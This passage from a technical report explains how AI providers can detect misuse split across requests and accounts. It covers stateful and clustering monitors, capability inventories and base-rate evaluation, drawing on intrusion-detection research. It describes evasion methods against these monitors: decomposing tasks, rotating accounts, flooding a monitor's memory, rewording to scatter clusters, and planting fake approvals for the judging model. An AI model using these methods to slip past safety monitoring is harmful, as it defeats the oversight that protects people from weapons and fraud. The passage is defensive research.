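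This error is small for one job. But if an honest customer has 20 such jobs and the provider pools them as independent, the combined score is 4.47, the same score that looked so suspicious above. Random errors tend to cancel out as the provider adds more jobs, but a wrong baseline pushes every score the same way, so the honest customers with the most jobs would look the most suspicious.

The baseline should therefore come from ordinary jobs with the same original model and roughly the same kind and amount of data. Kashmiri text and protein sequences affect a model differently from customer-service chats. A large provider should have thousands of past jobs to draw on, but some will be attacks it missed, which will make the baseline slightly too lenient.

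### Noticing a rise in failures

To compare jobs, the provider must know which ones to compare. It can instead track a total for the whole platform and look for the operator only when that total rises.

Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, used this approach to find attackers guessing passwords to computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory through SSH, a system for remote login. The attackers spread their guesses over many machines, so that each machine failed no more often than a forgetful employee. But together the guesses raised the number of failed logins across the laboratory.

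Javed and Paxson divided logins into groups of 100 and counted the failures in each. Normally there were about seven, with a standard deviation of 4.24. If every login had the same independent 7% chance of failing, the standard deviation would be about 2.6, but people who have forgotten their password tend to fail several times in a row.

They then applied a cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which adds up small increases until they become convincing:

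Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + Yₙ − μ − k)

Here Yₙ is the number of failures in the latest group, μ is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The running total S starts at zero and can't go below it. The alarm goes off when S rises above a threshold, H.

Javed and Paxson wanted to detect ten extra failures per group, and set k to half of that. With μ = 7 and k = 5, each group adds its failures minus 12. They chose H = 20. Here is an invented example:

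| Group | Failures | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | +5 | 5 |
| 3 | 18 | +6 | 11 |
| 4 | 16 | +4 | 15 |
| 5 | 19 | +7 | 22, alarm |

A simple alarm set at three standard deviations above the average, which is 20 failures, would have missed the attack because none of these groups had that many.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect an attack:

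| H | Groups between false alarms | Groups needed to detect ten extra failures per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 144 | 3 |
| 20 | 3,720 | 5 |
| 30 | 99,548 | 7 |

These averages come from a model of honest users' mistakes that seems to have been too optimistic. The laboratory had about five groups of logins a day, so one false alarm per 3,720 groups is about one every two years, or roughly four over the eight years of data. Javed and Paxson give the expected number as 16, which looks like an arithmetic error. When they removed likely attackers from the data and ran the test, they got 12 false alarms. One possible reason there were more than four is that the normal failure rate changed from year to year, while the test used a single average from 2005 to 2008.

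### Finding who caused the rise

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not who is responsible. Javed and Paxson first removed the machine with the most failures and ran the test again. About three-quarters of the time, the alarm disappeared, which meant a single source had caused it, and they set the case aside.

They then removed people who were probably making mistakes. They treated a person's failed logins as innocent if someone had previously logged in from the same address with the same username. They didn't clear everyone at the address, because several people might share it.

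Finally, they looked, mostly by hand, for signs that the remaining machines were working together. In 62 of the 90 real attack periods, the machines had targeted the same set of computers. In another 25, they had all tried the username "root", and in the other three there was no obvious connection.

The test flagged 99 periods, nine of them false alarms. Javed and Paxson identified 9,306 attacking machines and wrongly included 37 innocent ones. They grouped the attacks into 35 campaigns. Two of these had broken in, one apparently without the laboratory ever noticing. Nobody had a complete list of attacks, so the recall is unknown.

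### Applying the test to rejected uploads

An AI provider could use the same method on rejected training files. If an operator keeps submitting variations of a file from different accounts, no single account has many rejections, but the total across all accounts rises. This is only a proposal, and the provider would have to measure its own normal rejection rate.

Counting rejections per 100 uploads, as Javed and Paxson did with logins, makes more sense than counting them per day. OpenAI, for instance, is winding down fine-tuning, so its daily rejections could fall even during an attack.

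The provider's own changes can also cause a rise in failures. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a customer describes a dataset that had passed OpenAI's safety tests and then failed with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. To catch such problems, a provider could regularly run a fixed set of files and models through its checks. If files or models that used to pass start failing, the cause is probably the checks and not an operator.

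After an alarm, the provider could look for participants in much the same way:

1. Remove the account with the most rejections and see whether the alarm remains. One company's broken script could easily cause a rise.
2. Set aside uploads that closely resemble data the same account has successfully used before. Clearing the whole account would be riskier, because someone may have stolen or bought it.
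3. Compare the remaining files, their settings and the reasons for rejection, and look for groups that match.
4. Check whether any similar files were accepted, since those may be the attempts that worked.

The last step matters most, because a rejected file has already failed to do any harm.

The main weakness of the platform-wide test is that, with Javed and Paxson's settings, it raises an alarm only after about 50 extra rejections over 500 uploads. An operator who succeeds on the fifth try would never be noticed. The provider could run separate tests on smaller sets of accounts, such as new ones, where a few extra rejections would stand out more. But each test adds false alarms, and 20 independent tests with H = 20 would produce one about every 186 groups instead of every 3,720. No version of the test will catch an operator whose first file gets through.

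## Recognising a harmful task split into harmless-looking requests

The parts of a decomposed request may share only a purpose, whereas near-copies of a training file, or 8,000 uses of one prompt template, also share wording.

A provider needs a stateful monitor to connect such requests. This kind of monitor judges each request together with earlier ones from the same account or other accounts. The simplest monitors have no memory of earlier requests, and their results show how much improvement memory has to provide.

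### Scoring one request

A monitor is usually a language model that reads a request and scores how suspicious it is. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025, previously titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how well this works on split tasks. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused, weak models got wrong, and strong models without safeguards could answer.

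GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. A weak model that split each question into parts, asked GPT-5 each part and combined the replies got 50.6% right.

The researchers then tested whether a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, could tell the parts of refused questions from the parts of questions that models answer freely. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The classifier scored 0.60, and 0.76 after training on a fifth of the data. It did better on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of refusing, scoring 0.71 before training and 0.89 after.

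### Reading the whole conversation

If all the parts arrive in one conversation, a monitor can reread the conversation whenever a message arrives. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor of this kind in 2025, together with DecomposedHarm, a collection of split tasks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes the monitor as seeing every message so far and judging what the tasks would accomplish together. Yueh-Han and colleagues also found that mixing in random harmless requests made the harmful ones harder to recognise.

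Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from DecomposedHarm and turned them into full conversations with an AI agent. The harmful tasks had 3 to 13 parts, typically 7. Monitors that judged what the agent was doing separated the harmful conversations from the harmless ones with an AUC of 0.95.

That score counts an alarm at any point in the conversation as a success. The researchers also checked whether the first alarm came after the agent first committed to something harmful but before it carried out the overall goal. All 17 monitor set-ups did poorly on this test when the task was split. The test counts early alarms as failures as well as late ones. An early alarm matters if it interrupts the agent, but much less if it only prompts someone to check the conversation. A late alarm is a bigger problem because the operator already has what they wanted.

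A monitor like this also forgets everything when the operator opens a new conversation.

### Remembering one user's requests

One way to detect a split task is to keep each user's recent requests and read them together. In the 2025 benchmark, a rolling window of about 30 requests worked when half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but an attacker could defeat it by sending enough harmless requests to push the harmful ones out of the window.

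Brown and colleagues then kept the 30 most suspicious requests from the user's whole history and had a language model judge the user from that list. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86. With the smaller Llama-Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends heavily on how well the judge can reason about the requests.

Most of the flags were still wrong. When one in 1,000 of an attacker's requests was harmful and the researchers set the detector to catch 90% of attacks, its precision was 13.9%. The paper also lists a "false positive rate" for this test, but the values are one minus the precision, so they don't measure the share of harmless users the detector would flag.

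### Grouping requests from different accounts

An operator who rotates accounts evades monitors that track each user separately. A monitor can instead group requests by topic, regardless of who sent them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such a monitor and tested it on hacking exercises. In their attacks, a weak open-weight model gave parts of an exercise to a stronger model, which never saw the whole task. The weak model solved none of the exercises alone and 37% to 40% with this method. At modest false positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught about 20% of these attacks, but almost all attacks that were split within a single conversation.

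The new monitor handles each request as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the text's meaning into numbers, as in the first step of SimHash.
3. The system compares these numbers with the centre of every existing cluster of requests. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is similar enough and otherwise starts a new one. The centre moves slightly as requests join.
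4. The cluster keeps the request and its score in a list, without exact duplicates and with the most suspicious entries first.
5. If the request is fairly suspicious, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence, the system calls a second language model.
6. The second model reads the request beside the cluster's most suspicious earlier entries, and allows or refuses it. Its instructions tell it to treat related steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session.

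A cluster has enough evidence when its highest few scores each meet a minimum and add up to at least a set total. Suppose the provider refuses any request that scores at least 0.8, and calls the second model when a cluster's top four scores are each at least 0.3 and add up to at least 1.6. Four accounts send related requests that score 0.5, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.35. Each score is well below the refusal threshold, but they add up to 1.7, so the second model reads all four requests.

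Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. If a million conversations form 5,000 clusters, each request needs 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. About 99% of requests took little longer than with an ordinary monitor, and the rest had a noticeable extra delay.

### How much the grouping helped

For the main test, Brown and colleagues hid 50 attack tasks among harmless conversations taken from records of coding agents and web assistants. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

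| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

In the researchers' example of a stream with 27,200 harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means refusing something in about 400 of them. At that rate, the stateful monitor would catch about 33 of 50 campaigns and the ordinary monitor 27 or 28. The reduction in false alarms at 85% recall looks more valuable, since it halves the number of honest customers affected.

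The recall figures overstate success in one respect, because refusing a single request doesn't necessarily stop a campaign. The operator can ask again in other words or from another account.

The paper also reports that the monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, a measure called TTD99 fell from 37.2 attacker steps to 25.4. Judging by its name, TTD99 is probably the 99th percentile of time to detection, meaning the number of steps an attacker completes before the first alarm. If so, it depends largely on the missed campaigns, because the stateful monitor missed 15% of campaigns and the researchers scored each of those at its full length. The improvement is therefore a poor guide to how much sooner the monitor stops a typical campaign.

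Brown and colleagues say the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. One likely reason is that clusters fill up with borderline requests from honest users. In the example above, suppose one harmless request in 100 scores at least 0.4. A cluster of 1,000 harmless requests would contain about ten of these, and any four would be enough to call the second model. A busy topic would then trigger a review even without any misuse, and the few entries the second model can read might all be harmless.

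### Two months of attempts to beat it

Six red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent two months testing successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which a real operator couldn't.

They found two main faults. First, changing the vocabulary or file names could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters, so that none gathered enough evidence quickly. They fixed this by matching each request to a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. Second, ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. The final version removes duplicates, ranks the rest by suspicion and shows the second model only the top entries.

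Both repairs make sense, but the paper doesn't report recall or false positive rates before and after them. The ranking also doesn't solve the problem of busy clusters, where the top entries may be borderline requests from many honest people.

Some red-teamers tried to mislead the second model by planting false approvals and classifier results in their prompts. The monitor caught 528 of those 644 sessions, or 82%. It also caught all 29 sessions that split a task within one conversation.

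Unexpectedly, the monitor also helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks, because people who find a promising method keep trying variations of it, even after switching to another user ID. This persistence fits Anthropic's account of a company that tested thousands of extraction techniques before its main campaign. The monitor flagged a request more often when there was more related activity in other sessions, whereas more text from the same conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens.

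### Teaching the monitor to group by purpose

General similarity of meaning is a poor way to link the parts of a plan when they concern different subjects. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an embedding model to group requests by purpose instead. They collected 8,681 harmful goals and split each into parts. Training moved the embeddings of each goal's parts closer to one another and to that of a plain statement of the goal. It moved harmless requests away from these groups but not closer together, since people who ask harmless questions about related subjects rarely share a plan.

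TwinGate blocks a new request if it is close enough to any earlier one. To avoid blocking popular harmless questions, it first uses an untrained embedding model to check whether somebody has already asked nearly the same thing. If so, it repeats its earlier decision.

The system uses no account data. In a test on new goals, it blocked at least one part of about 76% of harmful goals and fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In a related test, the first block came on average at part 2.65, so the attacker typically got one or two answers first. A monitor based on Yueh-Han and colleagues' design blocked more than 10% of harmless requests. That comparison is probably unfair to their design, which is meant for one user's conversation and was applied here to a stream of requests from different users.

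Memory is a practical limit. One graphics processor with 40 GB of memory held six million requests, and a provider receiving 100 million requests a day would fill it in under an hour and a half. Sun and colleagues made the memory cover more traffic by merging similar old entries. Detection held up well when the memory had room for only a quarter of the traffic, even with the parts of each attack spaced as far apart as possible, but it worsened noticeably at 15% and collapsed at 10%. If the same ratio held for a month of traffic, the provider would need room for about 750 million entries, or at least 125 such processors, which a large provider could afford.

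### Keeping an inventory of capabilities

All these monitors have to decide which requests look suspicious enough to remember. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) instead records what the user has obtained. Experts first list the capabilities each kind of attack requires. For phishing, the list might include a login form and a persuasive email.

After each session, a language model reads the assistant's output and fills in a row of bits, with a 1 for each capability the session produced. Magnet combines the rows with OR, which gives a 1 if any row has a 1 in that position. Here is an invented user whose sessions cover most of a five-part attack:

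| Session | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inventory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The user has four of the five capabilities. Magnet raises an alarm when this share passes a threshold the provider chooses. Harmless sessions and repeated requests don't change the inventory, so an attacker can't push anything out of it. Reading the output also makes a false explanation less useful, because a working login form is the same whatever reason the user gave.

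Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. Magnet's precision in the table is calculated from its recall and F1.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 84.0% |

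These rates fit a set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases almost exactly. On such a set, Magnet would have caught 126 attacks with six false alarms, and the session-by-session detector would have caught 75 with three. Looking across sessions clearly helps, but Magnet's lead over the list of 20 messages is only five attacks, which is too few to show that an inventory is better.

The gap between Magnet and the list widened when the researchers copied one attack session's messages many times to crowd other evidence out of the list. With 25 copies, the list's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

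Magnet covers only attacks that an expert has already broken into parts, and the attack data came from just two cases, phishing and an incendiary device. If an operator used a new kind of plan, the inventory would stay empty.

### Choosing what to remember

The list of 20 messages in that comparison was modelled on a design in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), which introduced a test called CSTM-Bench. Azarafrooz gave the same language model three views of a series of sessions: one session at a time, the full log, or a memory of the 50 highest-ranked messages.

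The test has two sets of 26 attacks. For the second set, another model reworded many of the sessions that revealed an attack on their own. Both sets use the same 14 difficult harmless cases, which resemble attacks.

| What the model read | Caught, original | Caught, reworded | False alarms on difficult cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
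| The 50 highest-ranked messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

Giving the model the full log worked worse than giving it a selection from the log. Nearly all the logs filled less than a tenth of the model's context window, so length limits don't explain the difference. In six of the reworded attacks, the model flagged at least one session when shown that session alone, but missed the attack in the full log, where ordinary-looking sessions surrounded the evidence.

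So CSTM-Bench favours a short list of messages, while the flooding test shows how an attacker might exploit such a list. The two results are compatible, because Azarafrooz didn't test flooding, and Isak and Dressman used a shorter list with a different ranking method. A provider could keep both records, using the inventory to detect that the parts are accumulating and the messages to show a reviewer what they were.

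Both tests also give the detector sessions that are already grouped. Magnet's sessions belong to one user ID, and each CSTM-Bench scenario is supplied as a set. A provider facing a campaign across many accounts has to work out which sessions belong together.

### Joining the inventories of linked accounts

Isak and Dressman leave the case of one operator using several accounts to future work, but suggest that payment details, devices and network addresses could link the accounts. The natural extension is to take the OR over every account in a linked group, but this fails when the group is large.

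Suppose an attack requires five capabilities, and a harmless account picks up any given one with a probability of 1% in a month. If these events are independent, a single account gets all five with a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. In a group of n accounts, the chance that at least one has a given capability is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The chance that the group has all five is therefore:

(1 − 0.99ⁿ)⁵

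| Accounts in the group | Chance of holding all five |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000001% |
| 10 | 0.0008% |
| 50 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 200 | 49% |
| 500 | 97% |

The provider would learn almost nothing from an alarm on a group of 500 except that the group is large. A lower threshold makes this worse. If four of the five capabilities were enough, a harmless group of 100 would trigger the alarm 40% of the time instead of 10%.

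Real accounts aren't independent. Staff at a security company will pick up many of these capabilities, while staff at a translation agency will pick up hardly any. Fewer groups than the table suggests would probably trigger the alarm, but those that did would often be companies with a good reason for their requests.

A time limit is the easiest remedy. If capabilities expire after a week and harmless accounts gain them at a steady rate, the chance for 500 accounts falls from 97% to about 19% in any one week. But that chance recurs every week, and an operator who spreads the work over two months escapes detection.

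Instead of merging the accounts, the provider can weight each one by the probability of its link. Suppose an account under review has a 17% chance of sharing an operator with each of 500 others. Each of those accounts then supplies a given capability with a probability of 0.17 × 1%, and the chance that the operator holds all five capabilities falls to about 6%, if the links are independent. If each link had a probability of 99.95%, that chance would still be 97%, so this method helps when links are weak but not when the accounts certainly belong together, as with a company or reseller.

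This calculation has to treat each account as a unit. If one account has three of the capabilities, another has the other two, and there is a 17% chance that the same operator runs both, then the chance that one operator has all five is 17%. Multiplying by 17% again for each capability would wrongly make the evidence look negligible.

The provider could instead compare a group with harmless groups of the same size and kind. In a group of 500, about five accounts would have each capability by chance, so the provider would look for more than five. This would remove many false alarms, but it would also miss a campaign of five accounts inside the group, since one extra account per capability is well within ordinary variation.

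### Checking that the parts fit together

Looking at the parts themselves is probably the most informative remedy. A login page for one bank and an email about a different company's parcels don't make a phishing attack, even though they set the right bits. When Isak and Dressman labelled their attacks, they recombined the output of the separate sessions and scored the result against a checklist. A provider could do something similar after an inventory alarm, using a language model for the first review.

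A detector would have to avoid trying every combination of accounts. If a task needs five capabilities and five accounts hold each one, there are 5⁵, or 3,125, ways to choose one account per capability. A check that wrongly accepts one harmless combination in 1,000 would accept about three of these on average.

Direct links between sessions would narrow the search. The parts might name the same target, or code from one session might call a function written in another. In some of the Magnet attacks, a later session's input included output from an earlier one. A provider could fingerprint the model's answers and look for them in requests from other accounts, much as it can look for near-copies of a prompt. Colleagues also pass work to each other, so a match would show that two accounts are connected but not that they are doing anything wrong.

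The check finds nothing if the operator keeps the parts separate and combines them privately. The only evidence left would be that the requests could plausibly be combined into a harmful task, which is also true of many innocent requests.

### When nothing links the accounts

Sun, Zhao and colleagues studied this worst case in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026). They built 91 programming tasks that models refuse, which together require 365 separate functions. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions, so that a monitor couldn't succeed just by recognising the subject.

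One tested monitor had exact information about which function each request would provide, like a version of Magnet that interprets every session without errors. With a single inventory for all users, it stopped every attack but refused 22% of the matched harmless requests in the main test and 25% in a test on new kinds of task. With a separate inventory for each group of accounts that the provider could link, it refused no harmless requests, but it also stopped no attacks by an operator who used a new account for every request.

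Each task requires about four functions. Because the monitor can't distinguish the attacker's request from equivalent ones, it can be sure of stopping a task only by refusing one of those functions to everybody. If all the functions were equally popular, refusing one per task would block 91 of every 365 matched requests, or about 25%. Refusing each task's least popular function lowers this to 17.5%. The monitor in the test did worse than that because it had to decide on each request as it arrived.

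Protection falls in proportion to the refusal rate. Full protection requires refusing about 17% of these matched requests, so a provider that refuses only 1% and protects every task equally lets about 94% of attacks through.

The matched requests may be a tiny part of real traffic. If one harmless request in 1,000 asks for a listed function, refusing 22% of those requests affects only about 0.02% of all harmless requests. But the refusals would fall on the programmers and security engineers who need those functions, and some of them would be refused constantly.

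Sun and colleagues also adapted TwinGate and the 2026 clustering monitor to their data. When refusals were limited to 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones, neither stopped any attacks. TwinGate settings that met only the first limit blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated requests. Bowen Sun led both this study and TwinGate, so the comparison is unlikely to be biased against TwinGate.

These results are consistent with the earlier successes, because the harmful requests in those tests differed from most of the background in subject or purpose, and the monitors could learn that difference. Here, every harmful request had harmless counterparts that asked for the same thing. Real traffic probably falls between the two, with close harmless counterparts for common functions but few for unusual ones. A provider therefore has the best chance of stopping a harmful task at the request for its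 least common function.

Information about accounts can affect the outcome more than better analysis of requests. When the harmless requests for a function came from accounts the provider already recognised, a monitor could stop every attack by refusing newcomers, while blocking 0.8% of matched requests. This held only when the attacker had a single try. With two attempts at each part, 37% of attacks succeeded, and with 16 attempts, 92% did. Making new accounts expensive or slow to obtain would limit those attempts without any change to the monitor.

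## Testing the detector and setting its threshold

Attacks make up a large share of the cases in most published tests of these detectors, but they are rare on a real platform. A detector that did well in such a test could therefore overwhelm reviewers with false alarms when deployed.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them hostile, and a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags 90 hostile accounts. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 10,000, so only 0.9% of the flagged accounts are hostile.

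Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let p be the base rate (the share of all cases that are attacks), r the recall and f the false positive rate. Flagged attacks then make up pr of all cases, and flagged harmless cases make up (1 − p)f:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

When attacks are rare, 1 − p is almost 1, so precision depends on how f compares with pr. If the two are equal, about half of the alarms are real. In the example pr is 0.009%, so for half of the alarms to be real, the provider would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, which is less than a hundredth of its current rate. Better recall would hardly help, since even 100% recall would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%.

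| What the provider judges | Cases | Hostile | Recall | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000,000 | 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Clusters of accounts | 50,000 | 10 | 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Fine-tuning jobs | 100,000 | 10 | 56.2% | 1% | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |

The two rates in the last row are those of the auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built. The other figures are invented.

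Judging clusters works better here mainly because the false positive rate is ten times lower. Grouping accounts only doubles the base rate, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. A cluster contains more evidence than an account, so it is reasonable to hope for a lower false positive rate, but the provider has to measure it. Each false alarm about a cluster also affects more people. If the million accounts were spread evenly over the 50,000 clusters, 50 false alarms would put 1,000 harmless accounts under suspicion.

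*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a hypothetical small office network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. With 70% recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 58% of alarms would be real. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% would be real, even with perfect recall.

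Axelsson also asked how many false alarms people will tolerate. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time, though nobody had run such experiments in computer security. Investigators who review suspicious accounts full time will probably tolerate a higher proportion of false alarms, but a thousand false alarms for every six real ones is likely to be too many.

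### Lessons from the DARPA tests

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the most comprehensive tests of intrusion detectors until then, funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Real traffic raised privacy problems, so the laboratory simulated an Air Force base's network and added attacks, about 300 of them in 1998. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, who all worked at the laboratory, call both the traffic and the attacks "realistic" in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*.

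McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), objected that the laboratory had published nothing to show that its artificial traffic set off as many false alarms as real, harmless traffic would. Real networks carry a lot of odd but innocent data, such as floods of packets from faulty software that look just like an attack. As far as McHugh could tell, the simulation left out such data.

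The attacks were unrealistic too. Most targeted only a few machines, so a participant could have reduced false alarms by ignoring the other machines. McHugh didn't accuse anyone of doing this, but a detector that learns from data could pick up such a shortcut without anyone intending it.

Axelsson noticed that detection rates fell sharply on attacks the participants hadn't seen before, while false alarms didn't rise. Axelsson thought this was probably because the attacks changed between training and testing but the harmless traffic didn't. A detector that had learned a very narrow definition of normal behaviour would therefore not have raised more false alarms in testing.

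McHugh thought the most useful part of the 1999 tests was a follow-up exercise in which participants explained their detectors' mistakes. Many of the misses were easy to fix because developers had deliberately left parts of their systems unfinished. The false alarms were more worrying. They came from normal variation and harmless traffic that overlapped with attacks, and McHugh wondered whether that problem might be intractable.

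Sommer and Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why companies rarely used machine learning to find unusual network activity, despite extensive research on it. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding things that don't. Ordinary traffic also varies enormously, mistakes have serious consequences, and an analyst told that something is unusual still has to work out what it means. They advised researchers to target a narrow, well-defined kind of attack and to find out why a detector succeeds or fails.

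The same applies to AI providers, whose reviewers need to know what an unusual group of accounts seems to be working towards.

### Measures that include rarity and cost

Gu, Fogla and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability*, proposed combining recall, false positives and the base rate in one number:

C = I(X; Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the uncertainty about whether an event is an attack before the detector gives its verdict, and I(X; Y) is how much of that uncertainty the verdict removes. The score is I(X; Y) divided by H(X), so a useless detector scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. In one of the paper's examples, one event in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector that misses 10% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless events scores 0.14. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% raises the score to 0.31, while cutting the miss rate to 1% raises it only to 0.18.

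The score is hard to act on. The account detector in the first example scores about 0.37, but a safety team can't work out from that how many reviewers it needs. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) makes a similar criticism. It also shows that choosing the setting with the best score implies a particular weighting of missed attacks against false alarms. For one detector from the 1998 DARPA tests, that choice meant treating a missed attack as about 72 times as bad as a false alarm, although nobody had chosen that ratio.

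The alternative is to state the costs openly. If a missed attack costs M, a false alarm costs F and correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost per case is:

p(1 − r)M + (1 − p)fF

This works well when the provider can estimate M, as it might for fraud, but M is much harder to estimate for help with a weapon. There, Cárdenas and colleagues' other suggestion is more practical, which is to plot recall against precision at a realistic base rate and let people choose a point on the curve.

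### Deciding what to count

DARPA had set a target of 0.1% for false alarms, but McHugh pointed out that it hadn't specified 0.1% of what. McHugh argued that the unit should be whatever data the detector examines before deciding. The 1998 tests instead scored each network session separately. Their rules seemed to leave no way to go back and label earlier sessions when the last one revealed an attack, as a detector of split tasks has to do.

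| Unit | Useful for | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Blocking in real time | A long campaign counts thousands of times |
| Account | Decisions to restrict someone | One huge campaign can dominate the recall |
| Cluster | Planning reviewers' work | One campaign may be split over several clusters |
| Campaign | Measuring recall | Harmless traffic has no equivalent, so it gives no false positive rate |

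Suppose a test has ten campaigns, one with 900 accounts and nine with 10 each. A detector that catches only the largest has a recall of 91% by account and 10% by campaign. So it makes sense to measure recall by campaign and false alarms by cluster, and to report how many harmless customers the wrongly flagged clusters contain.

The unit for the false positive rate also needs to include a time period. A detector that checks 50,000 harmless clusters every day, with a 0.1% false positive rate per check, would raise about 50 false alarms a day. Over 30 days it would flag nearly 1,500 different clusters at least once if each day's errors were independent. In practice, errors would mostly recur on the same clusters, so the number would be lower, but the provider can measure it only by testing over a full month.

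### Building the harmless traffic

A provider, unlike Lincoln Laboratory, can test on its own logs, as far as its privacy rules allow. It can copy a period of real traffic and add test campaigns. The copy should include the innocent groups most likely to look like a campaign, such as university classes, resellers, security firms and companies with an account for each team.

A random sample of requests would break up most of these groups. If a class sends 100 requests and the provider keeps 1% of all traffic, only about one of them remains in the sample, leaving no cluster to flag. The provider should instead sample whole organisations and whole groups of linked accounts.

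Brown and colleagues took the harmless conversations for their 2026 monitor from public records of AI agents, many of them working on benchmark tasks. This is reasonable for university researchers, who can't get a provider's logs. But those records include no traffic from classes or security firms, so the monitor's false positive rates could be quite different on a real platform.

Real logs have the opposite problem, because some of the supposedly harmless traffic will be hostile. Suppose 50,000 logged clusters include ten campaigns that nobody has noticed, and the detector flags eight of them along with 50 harmless clusters. Counting all 58 as false alarms raises the measured false positive rate by only about 16%. If a better detector flags the same eight campaigns and only one harmless cluster, the same mistake makes the measured rate nine times the true one. Checking apparent false alarms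 by hand therefore becomes more important as the detector improves.

The test campaigns also shouldn't share accidental features. If they all come from one office network or use the same agent software, the detector may learn to recognise the testers.

### Splitting the data and testing enough of it

When the data is divided into training and test sets, all the accounts in a campaign should go in the same set, and so should all the accounts in a harmless organisation. With the usual random split, near-copies of one prompt or file would end up in both sets, and the detector could do well on the test just by memorising them.

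The split should also follow time. A provider might train the detector on traffic up to June, choose the threshold on July and August, and run the final test on September, so the test includes new products, customers and attacks, as real use would. It also matters that the threshold is chosen on different data from the final test. Egler and colleagues set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate on the same audits they used to measure recall, so their agent might do worse at that threshold on new jobs.

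Low false positive rates take a lot of data to confirm. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent harmless cases, the provider can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Confirming a rate below 0.1% therefore takes 3,000 harmless clusters with no false alarms. In the fine-tuning example, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0056% for half of the alarms to be real, and confirming that rate would take around 53,000 harmless jobs.

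Egler and colleagues' audits produced one false alarm in 100. Even if the audits were independent, that result would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate from about 0.025% to 5.4%, or about 25 to 5,400 false alarms per 100,000 jobs.

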